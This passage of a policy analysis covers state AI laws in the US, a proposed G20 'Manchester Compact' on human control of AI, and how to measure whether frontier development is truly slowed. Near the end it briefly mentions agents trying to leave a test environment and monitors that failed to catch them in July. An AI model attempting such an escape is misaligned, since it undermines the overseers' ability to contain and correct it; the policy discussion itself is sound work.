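States have moved faster. California already requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

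These laws make it harder for companies to hide danger but do little to reduce the profit from moving fast. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. Public reports may affect companies more than the fines, because customers, investors and courts can use the reports.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office explains in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could reassure each that the other accepts some limits. But a statement of principles would not change what either gains by racing. To do that,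 the compact would need a specific limit, a way to check it and a penalty for breaking it.

### What would count as success

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. By this definition, pacing succeeds only if dangerous capabilities arrive later than they otherwise would have at every leading company, including in models that the companies use only internally. The number of signatures, evaluators or delayed share offerings does not measure this.

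METR could check for this by repeating its measurement at Anthropic and making the same one at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. If Anthropic's pace fell while Google's rose, the work would have moved to Google. If the pace fell at all five companies, the slowdown would be real, though a chip shortage could have the same effect. Companies would also need to show that the extra time had produced results, for instance that their monitors now catch agents trying to leave a test environment, which the monitors failed to do in July.

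Anthropic will face a simpler test in January. It delayed its next model to work on safety and security, and its evaluators could say publicly whether that work is finished before training begins. If it is not, and Anthropic delays again while Google keeps releasing models, critics will find it much harder to argue that the first delay was only for show.
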